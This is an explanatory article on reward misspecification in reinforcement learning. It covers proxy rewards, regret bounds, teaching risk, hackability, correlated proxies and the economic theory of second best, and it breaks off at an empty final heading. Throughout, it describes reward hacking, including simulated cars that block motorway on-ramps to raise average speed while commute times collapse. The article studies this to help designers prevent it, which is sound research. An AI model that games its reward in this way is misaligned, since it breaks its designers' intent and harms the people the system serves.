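# Do Richer Proxy Rewards Reduce the Regret Caused by Reward Misspecification?

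## What are proxy rewards, reward features and regret?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what a designer wants from an AI system and the reward function used to train it. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score, and changes to score higher. Few designers can put everything they care about into that score, so they train on a proxy reward, a function that covers part of what matters. The system may then do well on the proxy and badly on the rest. An obvious remedy is a richer proxy, which includes more of what the designer cares about. Regret is how much the designer loses by training on the proxy instead of the real objective, so the remedy works if it reduces regret.

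### Policies, returns and the two rewards

A policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation, or state. A chess program's policy maps positions to moves, and a language model's policy maps a prompt to a distribution over answers. The reward function assigns a number to each step, and the return is the sum of these numbers over a whole run. Later rewards are usually weighted less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Because chance affects each run, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over all the runs a policy might produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

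The true reward is the function that scores behaviour exactly as the designer would want. In practice nobody can write it down, but in an experiment researchers can choose a true reward in advance, train the system on a different one, and measure how much true reward is lost. The proxy reward is the function that the system actually maximises. Designers either write it by hand or fit it to human or AI judgements. A fitted proxy is called a reward model and is usually a neural network. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system meant to serve its users' sense of well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or watch time instead. Relying on a proxy is normal, and Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for complex tasks it is often more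 accurate to regard any reward function as a proxy for the objective. When the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls or stalls, researchers call it reward hacking.

### Rewards as weighted features

A feature is a measurable property of a state, an action or an answer. A common way to build a reward from features is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results:

R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

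Here φ (phi) is the list of k feature values and w is the list of their weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently state the weights, so their method learns from an expert's demonstrations.

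Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) still use this form in *Asking Smarter Questions*, which simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table. The true reward depends on four features: the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, whose true weights are zero. If the person giving demonstrations happens to steer wide of the apple, the learned reward may still give the apple a nonzero weight. An input that correlates with the true reward in the training data but does not affect it is called a distractor feature.

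Because the reward is linear in the features and the weights stay the same throughout a run, the weights can come outside the sum. The expected return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same totals have the same expected return, even if they behave differently in other ways. If a proxy leaves out a feature, that feature's total can change by any amount without changing the proxy's score.

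### Regret

Write T(π) for the expected return of a policy under the true reward. Let π₁ be a policy that maximises T, and π₂ the policy that comes out of training on the proxy. Then

regret = T(π₁) − T(π₂)

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses this quantity for the case in which π₂ is optimal for the proxy. With a linear true reward, regret equals w·(μ(π₁) − μ(π₂)), the shortfall in each feature total times its true weight, summed over features. The formula uses the trained policy's feature totals regardless of which features the designer included in the proxy, so omitting one causes no regret if all the totals still match those of π₁.

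The definition of regret needs a small adjustment for language models, because training usually keeps them close to the policy they started with, called the reference policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) therefore compares a trained model only with policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The paper also divides the regret by the gap in reward between the best and worst of these policies, so 0 means the trained model does as well as the best and 1 means it does as badly as the worst.

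### Why prediction error is a different quantity

A reward model's prediction error is how much it disagrees with the true reward, or with human judgements, on some set of examples. It is much easier to measure than regret because it doesn't require training a policy. But a reward model with very low prediction error can still lead to a policy with very high regret.

One cause is that a large numerical difference may not affect behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a thousand leaves the best policy unchanged. Conversely, a reward scaled down almost to zero is numerically very close to its own negative, yet the two rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make both points in *STARC*. They also discuss other harmless changes, such as potential shaping, in which the designer adds a bonus for entering certain states and takes it back on leaving, so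 that the additions cancel over a run. They construct distances that ignore such changes and prove that these distances bound the worst-case regret from above and below. Computing these distances requires the true reward, so they can be used directly only in experiments and theory. Reward misspecification therefore covers only differences between the proxy and true reward that can change which behaviour is best.

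The more troublesome cause is that a test set samples one distribution of behaviour, and optimisation then moves the policy to another, where the reward model may be wrong. An error that is small in every state does limit the harm. Abbeel and Ng show that if their features miss part of the true reward, the learner falls short of the expert by an amount at most proportional to the largest error in any state. A small average error on test data does not guarantee such a bound.

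Wen and colleagues measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks policy performance. They trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. Accuracy and policy performance had a rank correlation of 0.753 when the policy simply picked the best-scoring of several answers, and 0.610 under PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model itself. Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different regret. *R-Align* (2026) reports a starker case, in which two judge models with comparable benchmark results each supervised the training of the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests and the other collapsed.

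A more accurate judge can even produce a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges of creative writing that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed examples at every size, yet the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Policies were compared by gold score, a stronger judge's rating that stands in for the true reward. That stronger judge was also a verdict-only model from the same family, and a small check with a different judge came out nearly even, 42 wins to 38, so the reversal may partly reflect which judge rated the policies.

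Some errors in a proxy reward do little or no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove in a simplified setting with a single prompt that a wrong score for an answer the model almost never gives has hardly any effect on training. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even speed up progress, because training might otherwise linger around that answer. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports that, in a simulated control task, fixing the weights on three features at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8 made almost no difference to performance, because those features rarely came into play in the data and the method already suppressed them.

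### Three meanings of "richer"

A proxy may be called richer than another because it has more inputs available. In this sense, a robot's reward model that receives the positions of both the person and the laptop is richer than one that receives only the laptop's position, whether or not training gives the person's position any weight. The extra input can help the model learn something that matters, but it can also lead the model to pick up a distractor.

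They may mean that the proxy has more scored terms. Someone has decided that a property should count and given it a weight, as when a designer adds a penalty for tilting the cup. The robot may already have been measuring the tilt. A bad choice of term or weight is a greater risk here than spurious correlation.

Or they may mean a more flexible function of the same inputs. In one test in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, the true reward contains products of two state variables, while the learned reward has only the square of each variable. No weights on the squares can reproduce a product. A separate test adds two or five product terms whose true weights are zero, which makes the function more flexible than it needs to be. This meaning overlaps slightly with adding new terms, because in the notation R = w·φ a product can be another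 entry in φ, even though it requires no new measurement.

In neural reward models, flexibility comes mostly from size. Raychev and colleagues trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and gave them all the same input, a prompt and two stories. With verdict-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating, on a chess-style Elo scale, of 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1549 with an 8-billion one and 1719 with a 14-billion one. This is good evidence for larger judges in this setting, but it doesn't show whether more inputs or more terms would have helped. The evidence on inputs, terms and flexibility is mixed, so anyone who claims that richer proxies work or fail has to say which kind they mean.

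### Three kinds of misspecification

Whether a new feature can repair a proxy depends on what is wrong with the proxy. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies and found that five of them led to a loss of true reward. They sort the faults into three kinds and explain them with examples from road traffic.

In misweighting, the proxy has the same features as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative weights. For example, the true reward might combine commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, while the proxy gives acceleration too little weight. The designer has to correct that weight. Adding a new feature wouldn't help, because none is missing, and adding a second acceleration term would only change the weight indirectly.

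An ontological misspecification uses the wrong stand-in for the intended concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of average commute time. If the better quantity is measurable, adding it as a feature can fix this, but it has to replace the old one. A reward that includes both speed and commute time keeps part of the faulty incentive. Pan and colleagues also classify as ontological a pandemic-response reward that covers health and the economy but omits political cost. This kind of gap is the easiest for a richer proxy to fix, because adding the missing term with the right weight closes it.

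Scope misspecification means measuring the right thing over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets. Fixing this requires more inputs, here from sensors on the local streets, so it is possible only where someone can take the missing measurements.

### A worked example

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The true value of an outcome is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. In the version used here, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system maximises the unweighted sum of whichever attributes the designer puts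 in the proxy.

When the proxy includes k attributes, the system divides the whole budget equally among them. Each included attribute reaches 10/√k, so the true value is 10√k. The best possible value is 20, with all four attributes at 5. The second column of the table gives the coverage, which is the share of the attributes the designer cares about that the proxy includes.

| Attributes in the proxy | Coverage | Level of each included attribute | True value | Regret |
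|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 7.07 | 14.14 | 5.86 |
| 3 | 75% | 5.77 | 17.32 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 100% | 5 | 20 | 0 |

The example also shows that a proxy with no prediction error in testing can still cause regret. Suppose diversity and well-being were both 5 in every outcome the designer used to test the proxy. Then revenue plus engagement plus 10 would predict the true value of those outcomes exactly. Maximising it would still drive diversity and well-being to zero, causing a regret of 5.86.

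Each added attribute lowers regret in the table, but this decline depends on the assumptions. The weights must be correct. If the designer adds diversity to the two-attribute proxy at ten times its proper weight, the system devotes nearly everything to diversity, the true value drops to 11.88, and regret rises from 5.86 to 8.12. The system must also reach the best outcome for its proxy, and it must not be able to inflate the measurements without delivering what they are meant to measure. Finally, the table assumes that no attribute can fall below zero, so a neglected attribute at worst contributes nothing. In the general model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the minimums may be far lower, and under certain conditions any incomplete proxy then leads to arbitrarily large regret.

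## When does adding a feature provably lower regret?

In the recommender example, each added attribute lowered regret, but the designer already had the right weights. More often, designers know which features matter but not how much. The oldest guarantee, from Abbeel and Ng, covers this case. They prove that when the true reward is linear in known features, a learner whose feature totals match an expert's earns nearly as much true reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

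### Matching an expert's feature totals

In their setting each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. Write μ_E for the expert's feature totals and μ(π) for the learner's. The gap in true return is w·(μ_E − μ(π)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the length of w, which cannot exceed 1, times the distance between the two lists of totals. So

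|w·μ_E − w·μ(π)| ≤ ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖ ≤ ε

for any learner whose totals come within distance ε of the expert's. The learner's regret is therefore at most ε plus the expert's own regret.

To get that close, the algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until no weights leave a margin above ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert's totals to within ε. This guarantee holds even if the algorithm never finds the true weights.

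In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's totals from a finite number of demonstrations, m. For k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner falls short of the expert by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

More features therefore require more demonstrations. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. If we tolerate a shortfall of 1 and set δ = 0.05, ten features require about 12,000 demonstrations and twenty require about 26,700.

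These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and real tasks may need far fewer. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block and a reward in roughly a tenth of the blocks. With all 64 features, the learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. It needed even fewer when it received only the features of the blocks that carried a reward, because it didn't have to use data to rule out the irrelevant ones.

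### The error that demonstrations cannot remove

If the features miss part of the true reward, more demonstrations will not make up for it. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, measure what is missing by ε_R, the largest difference in any state between the true reward and the best available weighted sum of features. This error adds 2ε_R/(1 − γ) to the bound on how far the learner can fall short of the expert. An error of ε_R at every step adds up to ε_R/(1 − γ) over a discounted run, and the factor of 2 arises because the error can both overstate the learner's value and understate the expert's.

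A new feature can never increase ε_R, because the old weights remain available with a zero for the newcomer. It does increase k. Syed and Schapire's analysis shows how the two effects combine. If the learner's planning errors are negligible and the demonstrations are long enough, the requirement is

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ), where ε′ = (ε − 2ε_R/(1 − γ))/3

Here k appears only inside the logarithm. Since the weights sum to 1, the error in an estimated return cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature total, so errors do not accumulate across features. Syed and Schapire believe the same improvement applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

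Suppose again that γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and that the designer tolerates a shortfall of 2. With ten features and ε_R = 0.05, the bound requires about 10,800 demonstrations. Adding an eleventh feature that doesn't reduce ε_R raises this by about 170. Adding one that cuts ε_R to 0.02 lowers it to about 4,300, because the missing part of the reward then takes up less of the tolerated shortfall and leaves more for sampling error. If ε_R were 0.1, the missing part would take up the whole shortfall, and no number of demonstrations would be enough.

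Knowing a feature's sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad, also helps. Syed and Schapire's algorithm uses the signs to improve on a poor expert. In their driving simulation, which had features for speed, collisions and leaving the road, one expert drove slowly and deliberately hit other cars, about 2.2 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed and hit nothing. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, but this roughly doubles the list and reduces the method to imitation.

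The linear assumption also supports a guarantee for designers who start from a faulty hand-written reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) add a learned correction to the proxy. They fit the correction to human preferences between runs of the current policy and runs of a reference policy, then retrain the policy and collect more preferences. If the true return is linear in known features and the environment is small enough to list its states, the total regret of one variant grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

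### Teaching risk

All of these guarantees weaken when the learner lacks a relevant feature. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) shows by how much. In its example, a human driver thinks in high-level concepts while demonstrating to a car that has only cameras and distance sensors.

Let A be the matrix that turns the true features into those the learner receives. In the simplest case it just deletes some of them. Certain changes in the true feature totals then leave the learner's totals exactly as they were. Scale the true weights so that w has length 1. The teaching risk is the largest change in true return that an invisible change of length at most 1 can cause:

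ρ = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

When the learner simply lacks some features, ρ is the square root of the sum of the missing features' squared weights. For the recommender with four equally important attributes, ρ is 0.87 when the learner has one attribute, 0.71 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with all four.

Suppose the learner matches the teacher's totals, as far as it can observe them, to within ε. Haug and colleagues prove that

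gap in true return < ε/σ + ρ·D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any direction perpendicular to the invisible ones. If the teacher is optimal, the gap is the learner's regret.

A new feature never raises ρ, because it can only remove invisible changes, but it can lower σ. Suppose a task has two features and the learner has only the first. Adding a second reading equal to the first feature plus 1% of the missing one reduces the teaching risk to zero, but it also reduces σ from 1 to about 0.007. The learner must then match the totals about 140 times more precisely to keep the first term as small as before. With noisy data, a near-copy of an existing feature may therefore be of little use.

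The bound is also loose, so it is a poor estimate of the actual loss. In the recommender, a learner might copy an ideal teacher's level of 5 on the attributes it can observe and leave the others at zero. It would lose 15, 10, 5 or 0 units of true value when it observes one, two, three or four attributes, while the bound allows losses of 24.5, 20, 14.1 and 0. Both the loss and the bound fall with each added attribute.

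Haug and colleagues use a row of five cells to show how badly a learner can do even when it imitates an expert perfectly. The cells have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image moves left and alternates between the first two. Both visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner that exactly matches the expert on what it can observe may end up with either policy. If the teacher doesn't know which one the learner will choose, demonstrating a mediocre policy that stays near the middle gives a better worst-case result. Supplying the missing features removes the problem because the learner can then tell the two policies apart.

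In their experiments, the teacher taught one feature at a time, and the learner retrained after each one. Each of 100 runs used a new 20-by-20 grid with 100 true features and random rewards, and the teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated features. The learner performed clearly better when the teacher chose the feature that most reduced teaching risk than when the teacher chose at random. A third method, which simulated the learner with every candidate feature and picked the best performer, did slightly better but took far longer and required the teacher to know the learner's algorithm. In a separate test with random sets of features, performance varied less as teaching risk fell, but many learners with high teaching risk did well, particularly when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones.

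### The cleaning robot

Teaching risk limits how much a learner can lose. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard. Under this standard, a proxy is unhackable if no switch between policies raises expected proxy return while lowering expected true return. A single pair of policies that the proxy and true reward rank in opposite orders makes the proxy hackable.

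"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Under the proxy [1, 0, 0], cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. The proxy is hackable because it ranks these two options in the wrong order. Adding the bedroom gives [1, 1, 0], which is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is deterministic, meaning that it either cleans a given room or does not. The kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms, so leaving it out can make two policies tie but can't reverse their true order.

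An unhackable proxy can still cause regret. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom but leaves the kitchen dirty gets the maximum score under the proxy [1, 1, 0] and has a regret of 1. The worst regret among policies that maximise the proxy is 2 when the proxy rewards one room, 1 when it rewards two, and 0 when it rewards all three.

A proxy that includes every room can still be hackable. Suppose the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are [1, 1.5, 3]. The proxy [1, 1, 1] ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, while the true reward ranks them lower (2.5 against 3). If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2] instead, the same proxy is unhackable. In Skalse and colleagues' summary, omissions are safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included.

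The safe two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. Under [1, 1, 0], the first policy scores 1 and the second scores 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions slope in different directions, some small shift in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and adjusting a stochastic policy's action probabilities can produce that shift. The result still holds if the set includes only policies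 that score nearly the maximum under the proxy, or only policies with a little randomness. For a finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable proxies exist as long as at least two of the policies differ in those frequencies.

By this standard, a richer proxy is no better until it is effectively complete. But a feature can reduce the harm while leaving the proxy hackable, because the standard treats a tiny reversal the same as a disastrous one and includes reversals that would never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues concede that the standard is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

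### What a higher correlation buys

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how closely the proxy and true rewards correlate over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. A proxy is r-correlated if this correlation is r, with r above zero. They define hacking as when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

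Let P be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, and G its gain in true reward. Both are averages per step, with later steps discounted, in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference policy. Let d be the square root of the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies' visits to states and actions. In plainer terms, d² + 1 is how many times more often the trained policy visits a situation than the reference policy does, averaged over the trained policy's own visits. As long as the trained policy does nothing that the reference policy never does,

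G ≥ (P − √(1 − r²)·d)/r

The value of √(1 − r²) is 0.8 when r = 0.6 and 0.6 when r = 0.8. If the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the formula guarantees an improvement in true reward up to d = 1.25 for r = 0.6 and d = 1.67 for r = 0.8. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove a tighter bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(d² − P²), which crosses zero at the same values of d. The table gives the smallest true gain each bound allows when P = 1.

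| Distance d | Original bound, r = 0.6 | Original bound, r = 0.8 | Tighter bound, r = 0.6 | Tighter bound, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | −0.33 | 0.13 | −0.29 | 0.13 |
| 5 | −5.00 | −2.50 | −3.32 | −2.14 |
| 10 | −11.67 | −6.25 | −7.36 | −5.17 |

Close to the reference policy, the better proxy strengthens the guarantee from negligible to useful, and at d = 1.5 it ensures a gain where the weaker proxy allows a loss. Far from the reference policy, it reduces the possible loss but doesn't rule it out. At d = 10, the trained policy spends its time in situations that it visits, on average, about a hundred times as often as the reference policy did, so a correlation measured on the reference policy's behaviour is weak evidence about them.

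Adding a correct feature often raises r. If the true reward is a sum of features that are uncorrelated under the reference policy, and the proxy includes some of them with the correct weights, then r² is the share of the true reward's variance that those features account for. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore means raising that share from 36% to 64%. If the features are correlated, adding a correct one may lower r, for example when it nearly cancels out another feature that the proxy still omits.

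The bound implies that the trained policy's regret is at most the reference policy's regret minus the guaranteed gain, when regret and gain are measured in the same units. A better reference policy can therefore lower this limit as much as a better proxy can. However, the bound may not guarantee any gain. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, yet no policy makes the bound positive.

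In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. This correlation broke down when they trained autonomous cars to maximise average speed with nothing to keep them close to ordinary driving. The cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000.

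### Why a lower average error may not help

Designers who learn a reward usually judge a new feature by whether it reduces the average error on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. But it also proves that, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

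The theorems are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on the rarest situations in the data. If a situation makes up one thousandth of the test set, the reward model can be wrong by 10 there and still have an average error of only 0.01. A policy that learns to always stay in that situation incurs an error of 10 at every step. To guarantee an error below 0.1 there, the designer would need an average error below 0.0001.

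*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a regret bound from a limit on the largest error in any state, much as Syed and Schapire do with ε_R. If only the average error is limited, regret can grow as a system searches harder. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes a system that generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. That answer outscores a random one with probability n/(n + 1), but for a fixed reward-model error, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors. Going from 4 answers to 100 raises the probability from 80% to 99% and the lower bound on worst-case regret about fivefold.

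The direction of an error matters as well. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that applies to any choice made with a proxy. Let f(x) be the true value of option x, g(x) its proxy value, and x* the truly best option. Then

regret ≤ min over x of [f(x*) − g(x)] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)]

The first term is small if the proxy gives at least one good option a fair score. The second is the proxy's largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if the proxy doesn't overrate any option by much.

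Suppose there are 1,000 policies, the best has a true value of 10, and the proxy is exact for all but one, which has a true value of 0 and a proxy value of 11. The average error is only 0.011, but the system picks that policy, so regret is 10. The bound is also 10, with −1 from the first term and 11 from the second. Now suppose the proxy is exact for the best policy and 11 too low for each of the other 999. The average error is about a thousand times larger, but regret is zero.

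Buckman and colleagues apply this to systems that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Even almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy may not prevent failure, because the data contain little information about the bad policies that the system might overrate. They argue that real tasks tend to have few good policies, many bad ones, and too little data to check them all. So a feature that corrects one severe overestimate, such as a missing penalty for blocking an on-ramp, can lower regret more than several features that improve the average fit. A new learned feature that introduces one severe overestimate can cancel out the benefit of all the others.

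### The conditions behind the guarantees

The positive results all need some control over reward errors in the states the trained policy will visit. Abbeel and Ng use imitation, since a learner that matches the expert's feature totals gains nothing by visiting states where the reward is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues limit the policy's distance from a reference policy, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for new preferences each time the policy changes. A designer who adds a feature and then optimises without any such control can rely only on the bound on the largest error, which can rarely be checked.

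There must also be a way to determine the new feature's weight or to do without knowing it. Enough demonstrations or preferences can provide this, and knowing the features alone can provide it in part. Liu and colleagues train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. They get better policies when they assume that the true reward is linear in known features, because this rules out many of the worst cases.

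Even when both conditions hold, most of these theorems give only an upper bound on regret, so reducing the bound does not guarantee that regret falls. A designer could add a correct feature, reduce the teaching risk, and still get a worse policy, as long as its regret stays below the new bound. Regret is certain to fall only when the new bound is below the old regret, as it is when the designer adds the last missing feature with the right weight and the system then finds the best policy.

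## Can a proxy with more correct features still do worse?

A proxy with more correct features can still do worse, even when every feature in it is correct and has its true weight. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes. Its owner cares about time saved (f₁), energy saved (f₂) and pedestrian safety (f₃), and the true reward is f₁ + f₂ + f₃. Route A has feature values (2, 0, 1) and route B has (1, 2, −3), so A's true reward is 3 and B's is 0.

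| Proxy | Score of A | Score of B | Route taken | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 2 | 1 | A | 0 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 2 | 3 | B | 3 |
| f₁ + f₂ + f₃ | 3 | 0 | A | 0 |

The one-feature proxy gives the right answer partly by luck. Route B saves energy but endangers pedestrians, and a robot that ignores both facts still chooses the better route, A. Once the designer adds energy, the proxy counts B's advantage but not its larger drawback. If the designer had added pedestrian safety first, the robot would have taken route A at every stage.

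To estimate how often this happens, suppose A's lead over B on each of the three features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Going from one feature to two then turns a wrong choice into a right one in about 18% of cases and a right choice into a wrong one in about 7%. Average regret falls from 0.29 to 0.13. So when the features are unrelated, adding a correct one lowers regret on average, though it raises regret in some cases.

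Adding a correct feature is more likely to make the proxy worse when that feature conflicts with one that is still missing. If the leads on energy and safety have a correlation below about −0.59, adding energy while leaving out safety raises average regret. A correlation that low could easily occur if the routes that save energy are mostly shortcuts through crowded squares.

### The theory of the second best

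Economists have studied a similar problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of the second best. An economy reaches its ideal allocation of resources only if a long list of conditions holds, for instance that every price equals the cost of producing one more unit. *Economic Policy with and without Maximizing Rules* (Lipsey, 2017) restates their theorem that if one market violates its condition, establishing the condition in another market may raise or lower welfare. A government that can't satisfy all the conditions therefore won't necessarily do best by satisfying as many as possible.

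In the robot's case, time, energy and safety should ideally have equal weight. Adding energy to the proxy makes energy's weight correct relative to time but incorrect relative to safety. Before that, energy and safety both had zero weight, so the robot at least treated them alike.

The theorem of second best also holds outside economics. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2020) separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies it to moral and political principles. But the theorem is narrower than people often suppose. Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that it concerns the ratios at which quantities trade off against each other, and that it applies only if either the value of the quantities or the limit on their combinations doesn't separate into independent parts. It doesn't show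 that getting closer to an ideal is generally a mistake. Schwarz argues that if the quantities are themselves the basic goods, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state may well be the closest one to the ideal.

The disagreement about what to do under ignorance is more useful to a designer than the theorem itself. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that a policymaker who has no idea how other distortions affect a market should follow the ideal rule there, because errors in either direction are equally likely. Lipsey replies that this works only if the economy started at its ideal. From any other starting point, he argues, a small change made in ignorance has a negative expected value, because a step in the wrong direction does more harm than a step in the right direction does good. He still agrees that governments should tax heavy polluters, and wants them to judge each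 policy on what they know about the case.

The calculation for the two routes favours adding the feature, but only because it assumes that the features are independent. A designer who suspects that the new feature conflicts with a missing one has a reason to leave out the new feature or to add both.

### When neglected attributes fall to their floor

An example with two options is enough to show that harm is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a system that can choose from a continuous range of outcomes and optimises until it can do no better.

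In their general model, the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and its true value U(s) rises with each of them. A resource constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which combinations are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so once the resources are used up, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a floor bᵢ, which may be far below the floor of zero in the recommender example. The designer gives the robot a proxy that rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

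Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove (Theorem 1) that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. If a missing attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it becomes one. If the set of feasible states with true value at least u is compact for every u, then for any given u, any incomplete proxy leads to a true value of u or less, provided the floor of some missing attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy for which this guarantee fails.

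Compact means closed and bounded, so a robot that pushes the world far enough in any direction ends up in a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. The proof uses compactness to find the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states worth at least u. If the floor is low enough, the robot can beat that score by sacrificing more of an attribute missing from the proxy. The new state is feasible and scores higher than every feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u.

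Leaving an attribute out of the proxy can be harmless when the condition fails. Suppose there are two attributes, the true value is s₁ + s₂, and the constraint is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. Optimizing a proxy that includes only s₁ pushes s₂ to its floor, but each unit lost from s₂ always allows a one-unit gain in s₁. The total stays at 0, the highest value the constraint allows, so regret is zero however low the floor is.

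In most real tasks it probably does become one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the increase in true value from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the increase in resource use. Their Proposition 1 lists three conditions that together guarantee compactness. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. U and C must both be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Each extra unit of any attribute must also use more than some fixed positive amount of resources. The first condition matters most. It holds when people care less and less about gaining more of something they already have plenty of, or when those gains require more and more resources.

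### A worked example with low floors

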